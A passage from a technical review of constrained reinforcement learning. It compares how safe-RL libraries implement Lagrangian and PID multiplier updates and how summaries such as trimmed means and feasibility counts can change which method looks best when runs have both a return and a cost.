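| Step size of λ | K_I, varied | 0.035 | user's choice | 3, applied to cost per step |
| Initial λ | 0 | 0.001 | user's choice | 0 |
| Division by 1 + λ | yes | yes | – | – |
| Observations normalised | yes | yes | optional | yes |
| Rewards | – | normalisation optional | normalisation optional | multiplied by 0.1 |
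| Costs | multiplied by 0.1 | normalisation optional | normalisation optional | – |
| Passes over each batch | 8 | – | user's choice | 6 |
| Minibatches per pass | 1 | batches of 64 steps | user's choice | 32 |
| PPO clip | 0.1 | 0.2 | user's choice | 0.3 |
| Policy network | 512 units, with LSTM | 64 and 64 units; 256 for Doggo and Ant | 64 and 64 units | four layers of 32 units |

The oldest package is Safety Gym's companion library. Its PPO omits the normalisation of observations and rewards that is common elsewhere and adds a rule that stops an update early, according to SourcePulse's summary of the code, *safety-starter-agents*.

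Some of these choices affect how hard the task is to learn. An LSTM is a network layer with a memory, so the policy in the 2020 code can use information from earlier steps that the other three policies don't receive. Other choices change the feedback loop between the cost and λ, which changes the range of multiplier settings that works.

Reward normalisation is one of these. It usually divides rewards by a running estimate of their spread, which tends to grow as the agent improves. In the earlier example with a reckless and a careful policy, the right multiplier was 0.27. If the divisor rises from 1 to 5 during training, the right multiplier falls to about 0.05, and the update rule has to lower the multiplier to match. SafePO's developers found that normalising observations consistently improved results. Normalising rewards did not help on every task, and they name the Hopper and Walker2d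 velocity tasks as the clearest exceptions. Two packages that differ only in this setting could therefore rank differently on different tasks.

The averaging window for the cost also matters. In the earlier example of a 20-episode batch, the average cost had a standard error of 6.7. Averaging over the last 100 episodes reduces it to 3 but introduces a delay. If the policy's true cost drops at once from 65 to the limit of 25, the 100-episode average is 57, 49, 41, 33 and then 25 over the next five updates. Under plain gradient ascent, λ keeps rising for the first four of these updates, by 80η in total, although the policy already meets the limit. A longer window reduces noise but makes overshoot more likely, so the best step size will depend on the window.

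The order of the updates can add a delay too. In the 2020 algorithm, the controller sets λ from the latest batch, and the policy update then uses the new value. The description in OmniSafe's documentation puts the multiplier update after all the policy updates, which would mean each policy update uses a λ that is one batch old. But the list of function calls on the same page puts the multiplier update first, so a user who reimplements the method from that page could choose either order.

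The amount of policy training between two multiplier updates varies even more. The 2020 code makes eight network updates, one per pass over the batch. CRAX makes 192 (6 × 32). SafePO uses minibatches of 64 steps, so a single pass over a batch of 20,000 steps takes 313 updates. More updates let the policy adapt further to one value of λ before λ changes again, although the learning rate and the clip also limit how far it moves. The same K_I can therefore change λ quickly relative to the policy in one package and slowly in another. The number of passes was also among the differences between the two PPO-Lag baselines that reversed Tetteh and Fleming's result on FormulaOne.

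### Why a step size for λ does not carry over

The largest difference in the table is probably the optimiser for λ. Plain gradient ascent changes λ by ηg, where g = J_C − d is the excess cost. Adam keeps two running averages,

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g and v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

and changes λ by

η · m̂/√v̂

The hats mark a correction for starting the averages at zero. The usual values of β₁ and β₂ are 0.9 and 0.999, and a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. If the excess stays constant, m̂ equals g and √v̂ equals |g|, so the step has size η in the direction of g.

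In an example from SafePO's documentation, the cost is 50 and the limit is 25. With η = 0.035, Adam's first step raises λ from 0.001 to 0.036, which gives cost a weight of 3% in the policy update. Plain gradient ascent would raise λ to 0.876 and give cost a weight of 47%. It would need a step size of 0.0014 to match Adam's first step, and that value would no longer match if the excess of cost over the limit changed. With η = 0.035 for both, the two rules agree only when the excess is 1.

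Adam's step also depends on the history of the run. Suppose the cost is 100 above the limit for 50 epochs and then 5 above it for another 50. By the end, m̂ is about 5.5, but √v̂ is still about 70 because v decays slowly, so λ rises by only 0.0027 per epoch. If the cost had been 5 above the limit from the start, λ would rise by 0.035 per epoch, about 13 times as fast. With plain steps, λ would be rising at the same rate in both runs by then.

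Adam acts roughly like an integral controller with K_I = η/√v̂, which in this example gives 0.0005 in the first run and 0.007 in the second. A SafePO user therefore cannot choose a step size from a sweep of K_I with plain steps, like that of Stooke and colleagues. Adam does make settings easier to share across tasks. If costs and the limit become κ times as large, the step size must be divided by κ² for plain gradient ascent but only by κ for Adam.

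The same property makes dividing by 1 + λ less important. When Adam also trains the policy network, as in CRAX, it largely cancels any constant factor in the objective, so the division matters mainly when λ changes quickly.

The codebases also measure cost in different units. CRAX compares the average cost per step with d/T, where T is the episode length. On Point Goal, where T is 1,000, an episode cost 25 above the limit is an excess of 0.025 per step, so a plain gradient step with a step size of 3 raises λ by 0.075. CRAX presumably uses plain gradient steps, because Adam with the same step size would raise λ by 3 at the first update. Per unit of episode cost, CRAX's default K_P of 10 is equivalent to 0.01 on this task, a tenth of the 0.1 in Safety-Gymnasium, although its nominal value is a hundred times as large. On Point Push, where episodes last 2,000 steps, it is equivalent to 0.005.

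These differences complicate comparisons between PPO-Lag and PID updates within a single library. In the 2020 sweep, the two rules differed only in the proportional term. In SafePO, PPO-Lag updates λ with Adam, whereas the PID formula sets it directly. With Safety-Gymnasium's K_I of 0.01, an excess of 25 adds 0.25 to the integral term each epoch, seven times Adam's 0.035. If the PID version breaks the limit less often, the cause could be the faster integral action, damping or both.

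### The same task in two packages

Tomilin and colleagues compared two implementations of PPO-Lag on Ant Velocity, a task in which a four-legged robot must run without exceeding 2.62 metres per second. They chose this task because a standard robot model and a speed limit specify it completely. They ran OmniSafe's PPO-Lag with default settings on the Safety-Gymnasium version, and their own PPO-Lag on the CRAX version. To align the two setups, they switched off CRAX's reward scaling and fixed the episode length at 1,000 steps. Both used ten seeds, two million steps and a cost limit of 25.

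CRAX and OmniSafe both ended with a return near 3,000 and a cost that oscillated around the limit. CRAX reached its plateau after about 1.0 million steps, compared with 1.9 million for OmniSafe, and overshot the limit by less. At the start of training, the return was about −10 in CRAX and −175 in OmniSafe. CRAX squashes every action into the permitted range, while OmniSafe's policy can output larger values, which incur an effort penalty before the simulator clips them.

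Tomilin and colleagues call this a sanity check, which seems right. Ant Velocity is a lenient test of agreement because the speed limit largely determines the return. In OmniSafe's published results after 10 million steps, 12 of 16 constrained algorithms had returns between 2,900 and 3,300 on this task, even though they handle the cost in quite different ways. The simulator and the training code also changed together, so nobody can tell which caused the faster learning or the smaller overshoot. Running each implementation on both simulators would separate their effects.

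On navigation tasks such a test would be more informative, but CRAX's versions have denser hazards and their scores are not comparable with those from Safety-Gymnasium. A rough comparison is possible between OmniSafe and SafePO, using the Safety-Gymnasium results that the first section quoted for SafePO:

| Task and method | SafePO: return, cost | OmniSafe: return, cost |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, PPO | 26.3, 48.2 | 25.4, 55.7 |
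| PointGoal1, PPO-Lag | 12.5, 37.6 | 13.0, 25.8 |
| HalfCheetah velocity, PPO | about 7,000, 933 | 6,922, 919 |
| HalfCheetah velocity, PPO-Lag | about 3,000, 0 | 2,946, 3.4 |

Returns in SafePO and OmniSafe agree closely. The only notable difference is in the cost of PPO-Lag on PointGoal1, which is 50% above the limit in SafePO and 3% above it in OmniSafe. OmniSafe reports a standard deviation of 35 for that cost. If that is the deviation across five runs, the 95% confidence interval extends 43 on either side of the mean, so the two results are compatible. Overlapping teams at one university wrote both libraries, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent codebases would be.

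### Independent tests of PID updates

In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) tried PID updates as a baseline for their own method, which aims to keep every episode within the limit and is the basis of PPOSauté in CRAX. They reported that, after much tuning, PID updates did not differ significantly from TRPO-Lag.

This result is evidence against a large advantage for well-tuned PID updates, though a non-significant difference does not show that the methods perform equally well. It is weaker evidence about robustness, because one method can work over a wider range of settings than another and still perform no better when both are carefully tuned. However, the need for much tuning is some evidence against the claim that PID gains are easy to choose by hand.

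OmniSafe's benchmark gives a broader picture, with final results on 14 Safety-Gymnasium tasks:

| | PPO, gradient ascent | PPO, PID | TRPO, gradient ascent | TRPO, PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an average cost of at most 25 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| Tasks with the higher return of the pair | 12 | 2 | 11 | 3 |

With TRPO, PID updates met the cost limit on more tasks than gradient ascent did, but with PPO they did not. PID had the lower return in 12 of 14 comparisons. If each rule were equally likely to have the higher return, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 1.3% of the time. Differences in cost may explain part of the difference in return, because a policy that breaks the limit can earn more. On PointGoal1 with PPO, though, the costs were almost equal (25.8 and 25.7), while the returns were 13.0 for gradient ascent and 8.4 for PID. These are final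 results, whereas Stooke and colleagues mainly claimed an improvement in cost during training.

Two other papers measured cost during training. Zhang and colleagues (2026), who proposed ADRC updates, used gradient ascent and PID updates as baselines in OmniSafe, with five seeds. They paired each rule with PPO, TRPO and two off-policy algorithms on CarPush and RacecarGoal. In all eight comparisons, PID updates had a smaller average violation and a lower average cost than gradient ascent. They reduced the size of violations by 3% with the off-policy algorithm DDPG on RacecarGoal, and by up to 49% with TRPO on the same task. Both rules were baselines for the proposed method, so the team had little reason to favour either. However, the eight comparisons cover only two tasks, so they are not eight independent confirmations.

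The best evidence comes from CRAX, where Tomilin and colleagues used ten seeds and new code. They define cumulative violation as

CumViol = (1 / (d(T₁ − T₀))) ∫ max(Ĉ(t) − d, 0) dt

Here Ĉ(t) is the measured episode cost after t training steps, and the integral runs from the start of training, T₀, to its end, T₁. The result is the overshoot averaged over training, as a fraction of the limit.

Cumulative violation is a rescaled version of the 2020 cost figure of merit, C_FOM, which sums the cost above the limit d across all iterations. With K evenly spaced measurements, cumulative violation is approximately C_FOM/(Kd). In the earlier example with costs of 40, 30 and 20, C_FOM was 20, so the cumulative violation is 20/(3 × 25), or 0.27. Noise inflates both measures, but dividing by K and d makes runs of different lengths and tasks with different limits comparable.

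On this measure, PPOPID did better than PPOLag on every task where either one exceeded the limit. The limit does not bind on Humanoid Height or Walker Pathway, which leaves at most six tasks. Both methods exceeded it on at least three (Point Push, Point Circle and Humanoid Velocity). If the two were equally good, the chance of PPOPID doing better on every task would be 1 in 8 for three tasks and 1 in 64 for six. PPOPID's consistent advantage is more convincing alongside the 2020 sweep and the results of Zhang and colleagues than alone.

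PPOPID achieved this with little loss of learning speed. Tomilin and colleagues also calculated reward efficiency, the area under the return curve divided by the length of training and by the best final return of any constrained method. It averaged 0.48 for PPOPID and 0.51 for PPOLag, and each method scored higher on some tasks. But at the end of training, PPOPID's average cost exceeded the limit on five of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty level, compared with one for PPOLag. The excess was never more than 1.5.

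A weak integral term might explain those small excesses. A proportional term is zero when the cost is exactly at the limit, so if the integral term is too small, the cost has to settle slightly above the limit to keep λ positive. CRAX's K_I is 0.01, while PPOLag's step size, which plays the same role, is 3. On Point Goal, the final cost is higher at the lowest K_P (28.3 compared with 25.1), which fits this explanation, but the same pattern does not appear on Point Push.

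### The sweep that still needs repeating

All these tests compare PID updates with gradient ascent at chosen settings. They support the claim that PID updates can reduce violations during training in other codebases. They don't show that PID updates work across a wider range of settings, because a method could do better at its default setting and worse everywhere else.

CRAX appears to contain the closest repeat of the K_I sweep. Changing K_I from 0.001 to 0.1 left PPOPID's return and cost on Point Goal almost unchanged, but this is weak evidence about the original claim. CRAX's sweep had no setting with K_P = 0, so it cannot show whether proportional control widens the range. It also used three seeds per value and reported final results rather than cumulative violation.

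It is also unclear how far the tested range overlaps with the original one. CRAX's three values are between 0.000001 and 0.0001 per unit of episode cost on Point Goal, while Stooke and colleagues found that proportional control worked well on DoggoGoal2 for K_I between 0.0001 and 0.1. The two packages scale rewards and costs differently, which could close this gap.

K_I may even have had almost no effect. CRAX caps the integral at 1.0. If the cap applies to the running sum, the integral term cannot exceed K_I, which is 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 in the sweep. By comparison, an episode cost 25 above the limit produces a proportional term of 0.25 on Point Goal. Logging both terms during training would show whether the integral term was negligible.

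A proper repeat would include K_P = 0, use the same optimiser for λ throughout and report the violation during training for every setting. Current software makes this practical. PPO takes 13 minutes per run on Reacher Reach in CRAX, and at that speed the 1,200-run design outlined in the previous section would need about 11 days on one graphics processor.

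## Summarising runs and tasks when there are two outcomes

A repeat of the K_I sweep with 1,200 runs would produce a final return and a final cost for each run. A paper has to reduce these to a few numbers, and the choice of summary can determine which method looks robust. The standard summary tools are designed for a single score per run, but constrained problems have both a return and a cost, and the cost has a threshold.

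### Tools for a single score

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, point out that most papers compare average or median scores across tasks and ignore the uncertainty that comes from having few runs. Four of the tools they recommend can be tried on eight invented runs of one method, with a cost limit of 25:

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
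|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 0 | 14 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 25 | 27 |
| Cost | 2 | 15 | 18 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 60 | 70 |

The interquartile mean discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. For the returns, it is (17 + 18 + 19 + 20)/4 = 18.5, compared with an ordinary mean of 17.5. If run 1 had returned −40, the ordinary mean would fall to 12.5 and the interquartile mean would stay the same. The median also resists extreme runs, but it uses only the middle one or two scores and so tends to vary more between experiments. With several tasks, the experimenter normalises the scores and pools all the runs before trimming.

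A performance profile gives the share of runs that score above each possible threshold. Here 75% of runs have a return above 15 and 25% have a return above 22. If one method's profile lies above another's everywhere, a larger share of its runs will score above whichever threshold the reader cares about.

The probability of improvement is the chance that a random run of one method beats a random run of another on the same task, averaged over tasks, with ties counting as half. If the other method returns 16 in every run, six of the eight runs have a higher return, so the probability is 0.75. It does not measure how large the improvement is.

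The stratified bootstrap puts an interval around any of these summaries. It draws runs with replacement, separately within each task, recalculates the summary, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Since the tasks stay the same in every repetition, the interval reflects how much the summary could change with new seeds, but not with new tasks. In a constrained problem, each draw should take a run's return and cost together, because the two are related.

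An interval of this kind does not describe how much runs differ, because it shrinks towards zero as the number of runs grows while the spread of the runs stays the same. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) stress this in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and recommend reporting the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the runs, divided by the range of possible scores.

### Trimming can remove the unsafe runs

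The eight runs have a mean cost of 28.5, which is above the limit, and an interquartile mean of 20.25, which is below it. Trimming removes the only two runs that break the limit, so the interquartile mean would be the same if their costs were 600 and 700. The problem can be worse with several tasks. If a method has the same number of runs on each of eight tasks, the top quarter that trimming removes can be all the runs from two tasks, so the method could break the limit in every run on those tasks and still have a low interquartile mean.

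Trimming returns is reasonable when measuring how well a typical run does, but a user concerned about safety cares mostly about the atypical runs. Patterson and colleagues note that animal researchers sometimes exclude animals that perform poorly, because they know of genes that cause poor performance on particular tasks. Reinforcement learning researchers have no comparable knowledge that would justify removing runs.

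Summarising each outcome separately also hides how the two combine within a run. Suppose the rival with a return of 16 has a cost of 24 in every run. A run picked at random from the eight then has a 0.75 probability of a higher return than the rival and a 0.75 probability of a lower cost. But only four of the eight are better on both, and two break the cost limit, which the rival never does.

Combining the outcomes into one score doesn't solve this. Subtracting a multiple of cost from return requires choosing a weight, which the constraint was meant to avoid. Giving every infeasible run a score of zero treats a cost of 25.1 as being as bad as a cost of 250. The performance profile adapts best to two outcomes. In a profile of cost, the height of the curve at the limit is the share of runs that exceed it, and the rest of the curve shows by how much.

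### A feasible average and a feasible run

The constraint J_C(π) ≤ d limits the average cost of a single policy over episodes. Ten runs produce ten policies, each of which may or may not satisfy the constraint. The average cost over the ten runs is the expected cost for someone who picks one of the policies at random before each episode. But a user who trains and deploys a single policy needs to know how often a run produces one that satisfies the constraint.

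The main results of Spoor and colleagues show how much the two can differ. The table gives their figures for two navigation tasks at a limit of 25, with ten seeds. For the last column, the costs of runs are assumed to be normally distributed with the reported mean and standard deviation.

| Task and method | Return | Cost, with standard deviation | Standard error of the cost | Estimated share of runs over the limit |
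|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button, fixed λ | 3.79 | 14.11 ± 4.93 | 1.56 | 1% |
| Button, gradient ascent | 5.59 | 26.73 ± 2.30 | 0.73 | 77% |
| Button, PID | 5.41 | 24.85 ± 8.39 | 2.65 | 49% |
| Goal, fixed λ | 23.80 | 25.48 ± 1.82 | 0.58 | 60% |
| Goal, gradient ascent | 22.83 | 25.52 ± 0.56 | 0.18 | 82% |
| Goal, PID | 24.73 | 30.84 ± 1.98 | 0.63 | over 99% |

On Button, the PID update counts as feasible because its mean of 24.85 is below the limit of 25. But the limit is 0.02 standard deviations above the mean (0.15/8.39), so about half the runs would exceed it. With the same spread, the mean would have to be about 11.2 (25 − 1.645 × 8.39) for 95% of runs to comply. It is also uncertain whether the true mean is below the limit, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about 19 to 31.

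On Goal, the fixed multiplier counts as infeasible with an average of 25.48. This is only 0.83 standard errors above the limit of 25, so ten new seeds could easily give an average below it. Gradient ascent exceeds the limit by a similar amount, 0.52, but its runs vary much less, so the gap is nearly three standard errors. Its true average is therefore probably above the limit, though only by about 2%. Spoor and colleagues note that no method qualifies as the best on this task because all three exceed the limit. The rule classifies averages of 25.48 and 30.84 alike as infeasible.

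The best method on Button depends on which rule is used. PID has the highest return among the methods that satisfy the constraint on average. If at least 95% of runs must satisfy it, only the fixed multiplier qualifies, and its return is 30% lower than PID's.

Spoor and colleagues ask whether users should train with a stricter limit than they need, and their results suggest that this can work. When they trained PID on Button with a limit of 10, the average cost was 15.56, with a standard deviation of 4.34. This average is above the limit of 10, but by the normal approximation over 98% of the runs would meet a limit of 25. Their return was 3.83, almost the same as the fixed multiplier's 3.79 at a similar cost. PID's apparent lead at the limit of 25 may therefore come mostly from using more of the permitted cost.

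The normal approximation is rough and sometimes fails badly. On the HalfCheetah velocity task at a limit of 25, PID has an average cost of 16.76 and a standard deviation of 28.28. A normal distribution with these values would put 28% of the runs below zero, which is impossible, and 39% above the limit. One run at 97 and nine at about 8 would give the same mean and standard deviation with only 10% of runs above the limit. Tanaka and Mahmood ran PPO and SAC, an off-policy algorithm, 100 times on each of 59 tasks. Only about 32% of the resulting return distributions showed no significant departure from normality in a standard test.

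It is also slightly unclear what the standard deviations measure. In the table, Spoor and colleagues describe them as accompanying averages over ten seeds, but in the caption of a plot of the same results, they describe them as covering the last 5% of training. If the standard deviations include fluctuations over time, the spread between runs differs from the one used here. A list of the ten costs would resolve this.

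### Variation between episodes

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a limit on expected cost allows single episodes to exceed it. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, therefore measure the average cost of a policy's worst 10% of episodes, called conditional value at risk (CVaR). They call a policy tail-safe if this average is within the limit, and look for policies that are safe on average but not in the tail.

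Variation between episodes and variation between runs need different remedies, but pooling the episodes from all runs makes the two indistinguishable. Suppose that the limit on expected cost is 25, and that methods A and B each produce ten policies, one per run. Under method A, every policy has a cost of zero in 80% of its episodes and 100 in the rest. Under method B, eight policies never incur any cost and two have a cost of 100 in every episode. For both methods, the pooled episodes have an average cost of 20, 20% of them exceed 25, and the worst 10% average 100. But all ten of A's policies meet the limit, while two of B's break it. A user of B can find the two bad policies by testing and discard them. A's policies all have the same distribution of costs, so a user of A would need a different constraint, such as one on the tail of that distribution.

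*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports enough to tell these cases apart. It tests one policy from each of ten seeds over 1,000 episodes, and gives the overall share of safe episodes and the lowest share for any seed. If a safe episode is one within the limit, the overall share would be 80% for both A and B, but the lowest share would be 80% for A and zero for B.

Pooling can also hide where a good result comes from. Tetteh and Fleming found that, in the Hard MetaDrive setting, most of the CLIP method's episodes with no cost and little return came from two training seeds. Part of CLIP's advantage may therefore come from two policies that hardly drive.

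### How the summary changes the ranking

Tomilin and colleagues summarise the CRAX results by counting how many of its 24 combinations of task and difficulty level each method is safe on, and how many it wins. A method is safe if its average cost is below 25, and it wins if it has the highest return among the safe methods. The next table gives both counts for five methods, along with the counts recalculated from the published averages when costs of up to 26.5 are also treated as safe.

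| Method | Wins | Safe | Wins, up to 26.5 | Safe, up to 26.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPOLag | 2 | 96% | 1 | 100% |
| PPOPID | 1 | 79% | 1 | 100% |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% | 5 | 92% |
| P3O | 8 | 71% | 8 | 83% |
| CRPO | 3 | 58% | 5 | 88% |

PPOLag is the safest method by the published count but wins only twice. P3O wins most often and is safe on 71% of the combinations. The choice between them therefore depends on whether a reader cares more about the percentage of safe tasks or the number of wins.

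Both of these counts depend on small differences in cost. PPOLag wins Point Goal at Level 1 with a return of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. FOCOPS has a higher return there, 37.2, but is disqualified because its cost is 25.1. With ten seeds, the typical confidence interval on this task extends about 5% either side of the mean, which is more than one unit of cost, so a difference of 0.2 is too small to distinguish them. PPOPID scores 79% only because it slightly exceeds the cost limit in five combinations. With the wider tolerance, it is as safe as PPOLag, and the two have the higher return about equally often (11 combinations for PPOPID, 12 for PPOLag and one tie). The tolerance does not remove the problem, because any threshold has results just above and below it, but recalculating the table at a second threshold shows which conclusions depend on the first.

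A method can also score well on the percentage of safe tasks while achieving little. FOCOPS is safe on Spider Lift at every level, with returns of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.0. Counting wins has a similar weakness, since P3O wins the hardest level of that task with a return of 0.1.

Chemingui and colleagues use normalised cost (the cost divided by the limit), which makes tasks with different limits comparable. But when it is averaged over tasks, a very low cost on one task can offset a violation on another. On the eight Level 1 tasks in CRAX, FOCOPS averages 0.62 and PPOLag 0.68, so FOCOPS looks safer, even though it exceeds the limit by 30% on Point Circle and PPOLag's largest excess is 1%. Averaging only the excess, with zero for every task within the limit, gives 0.038 for FOCOPS and 0.0015 for PPOLag, which reverses the order.

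Averaging over the last part of training reduces noise, but the result describes a series of policies, while the user will deploy only one. Spoor and colleagues average over the final 5% of each run, which is 1.75 million steps and almost 90 policy updates. Suppose one method's cost stays at 24 and another's swings smoothly between 5 and 41. The second has the lower average, 23, but its cost is over the limit 46% of the time.

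Final results also leave out constraint violations during training. In CRAX, P3O has the most wins, but it generally had the highest cumulative violation of the four methods compared on that measure. On Humanoid Velocity at Level 1, its average overshoot during training was larger than the limit itself, although its final cost of 19.3 was within the limit.

The ranking can also depend on the limit. On Button, gradient ascent is the only one of the three update methods with a feasible average at a limit of 10, but at 25 the other two have feasible averages and gradient ascent does not. Spoor and colleagues recommend testing at several limits for this reason, and suggest 50 and 150 for Button.

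### What a robustness claim should report

Agarwal and colleagues call on researchers to publish the results of all their runs. For a claim about hyperparameters in a constrained problem, a useful report would contain:

- The return and cost of every run, with its setting, task and seed. A sweep of five settings on four tasks with ten seeds needs only 200 rows, from which readers can calculate any summary they prefer.
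- The share of runs over the limit at each setting, with an interval. If none of ten runs exceeds the limit, the true share could still be as high as 26% (the one-sided 95% bound). Showing that it is below 5% takes 59 runs without a violation.
- Intervals over seeds, and also over tasks if the claim is meant to extend to new ones.
- A measure of excess cost during training, since two settings with the same final cost can differ in how much harm they cause on the way.
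- The full grid of settings, including those that failed, so that readers can see where the robust range ends.

Few papers report enough detail for readers to work out how many runs were feasible at each setting. The CRAX sweep covers a wide grid, but its tables give averages over three seeds without the individual runs.

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, study policies that adapt to a new task from the record of recent episodes, without changing the network's weights. Their method, A-Lag, adds a multiplier that rises after an episode over the cost budget and falls after one below it. They compare it with Safe AD, which has no such multiplier, in five environments with three training seeds each. They give readers more of what they need by reporting the violation rate (the share of episodes over the budget) and the excess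 cost averaged over all episodes, as well as average cost.

These measures can rank methods differently. With Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, A-Lag exceeds the budget in 18% of episodes and Safe AD in 36%. When they exceed it, A-Lag does so by about 12 on average and Safe AD by about 6, so the average excess over all episodes is about 2.2 for both. With HalfCheetah, A-Lag has a slightly lower average cost than Safe AD but exceeds the budget more often.

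Kwon and colleagues also publish the difference between the two methods for each training seed, and keep this separate from uncertainty about the tasks. For the tasks, they resample the test tasks and check whether the 95% interval for the difference in cost excludes zero. It does in three environments. The published differences allow a second check, a t-interval over the three seeds:

| Environment | Difference in cost by seed (A-Lag minus Safe AD) | 95% interval over seeds | Does the interval over tasks exclude zero? |
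|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom (grid world) | −0.57, +0.09, −0.73 | −1.5 to 0.7 | yes |
| CarGoal | −2.60, −3.79, −2.52 | −4.7 to −1.2 | yes |
| Ant | −0.65, −1.10, −2.68 | −4.1 to 1.2 | yes |

Only the reduction on CarGoal is clear across both test tasks and training seeds. In DarkRoom and Ant, the trained models differ over the test tasks, but three seeds are too few to show that retraining would give the same result.
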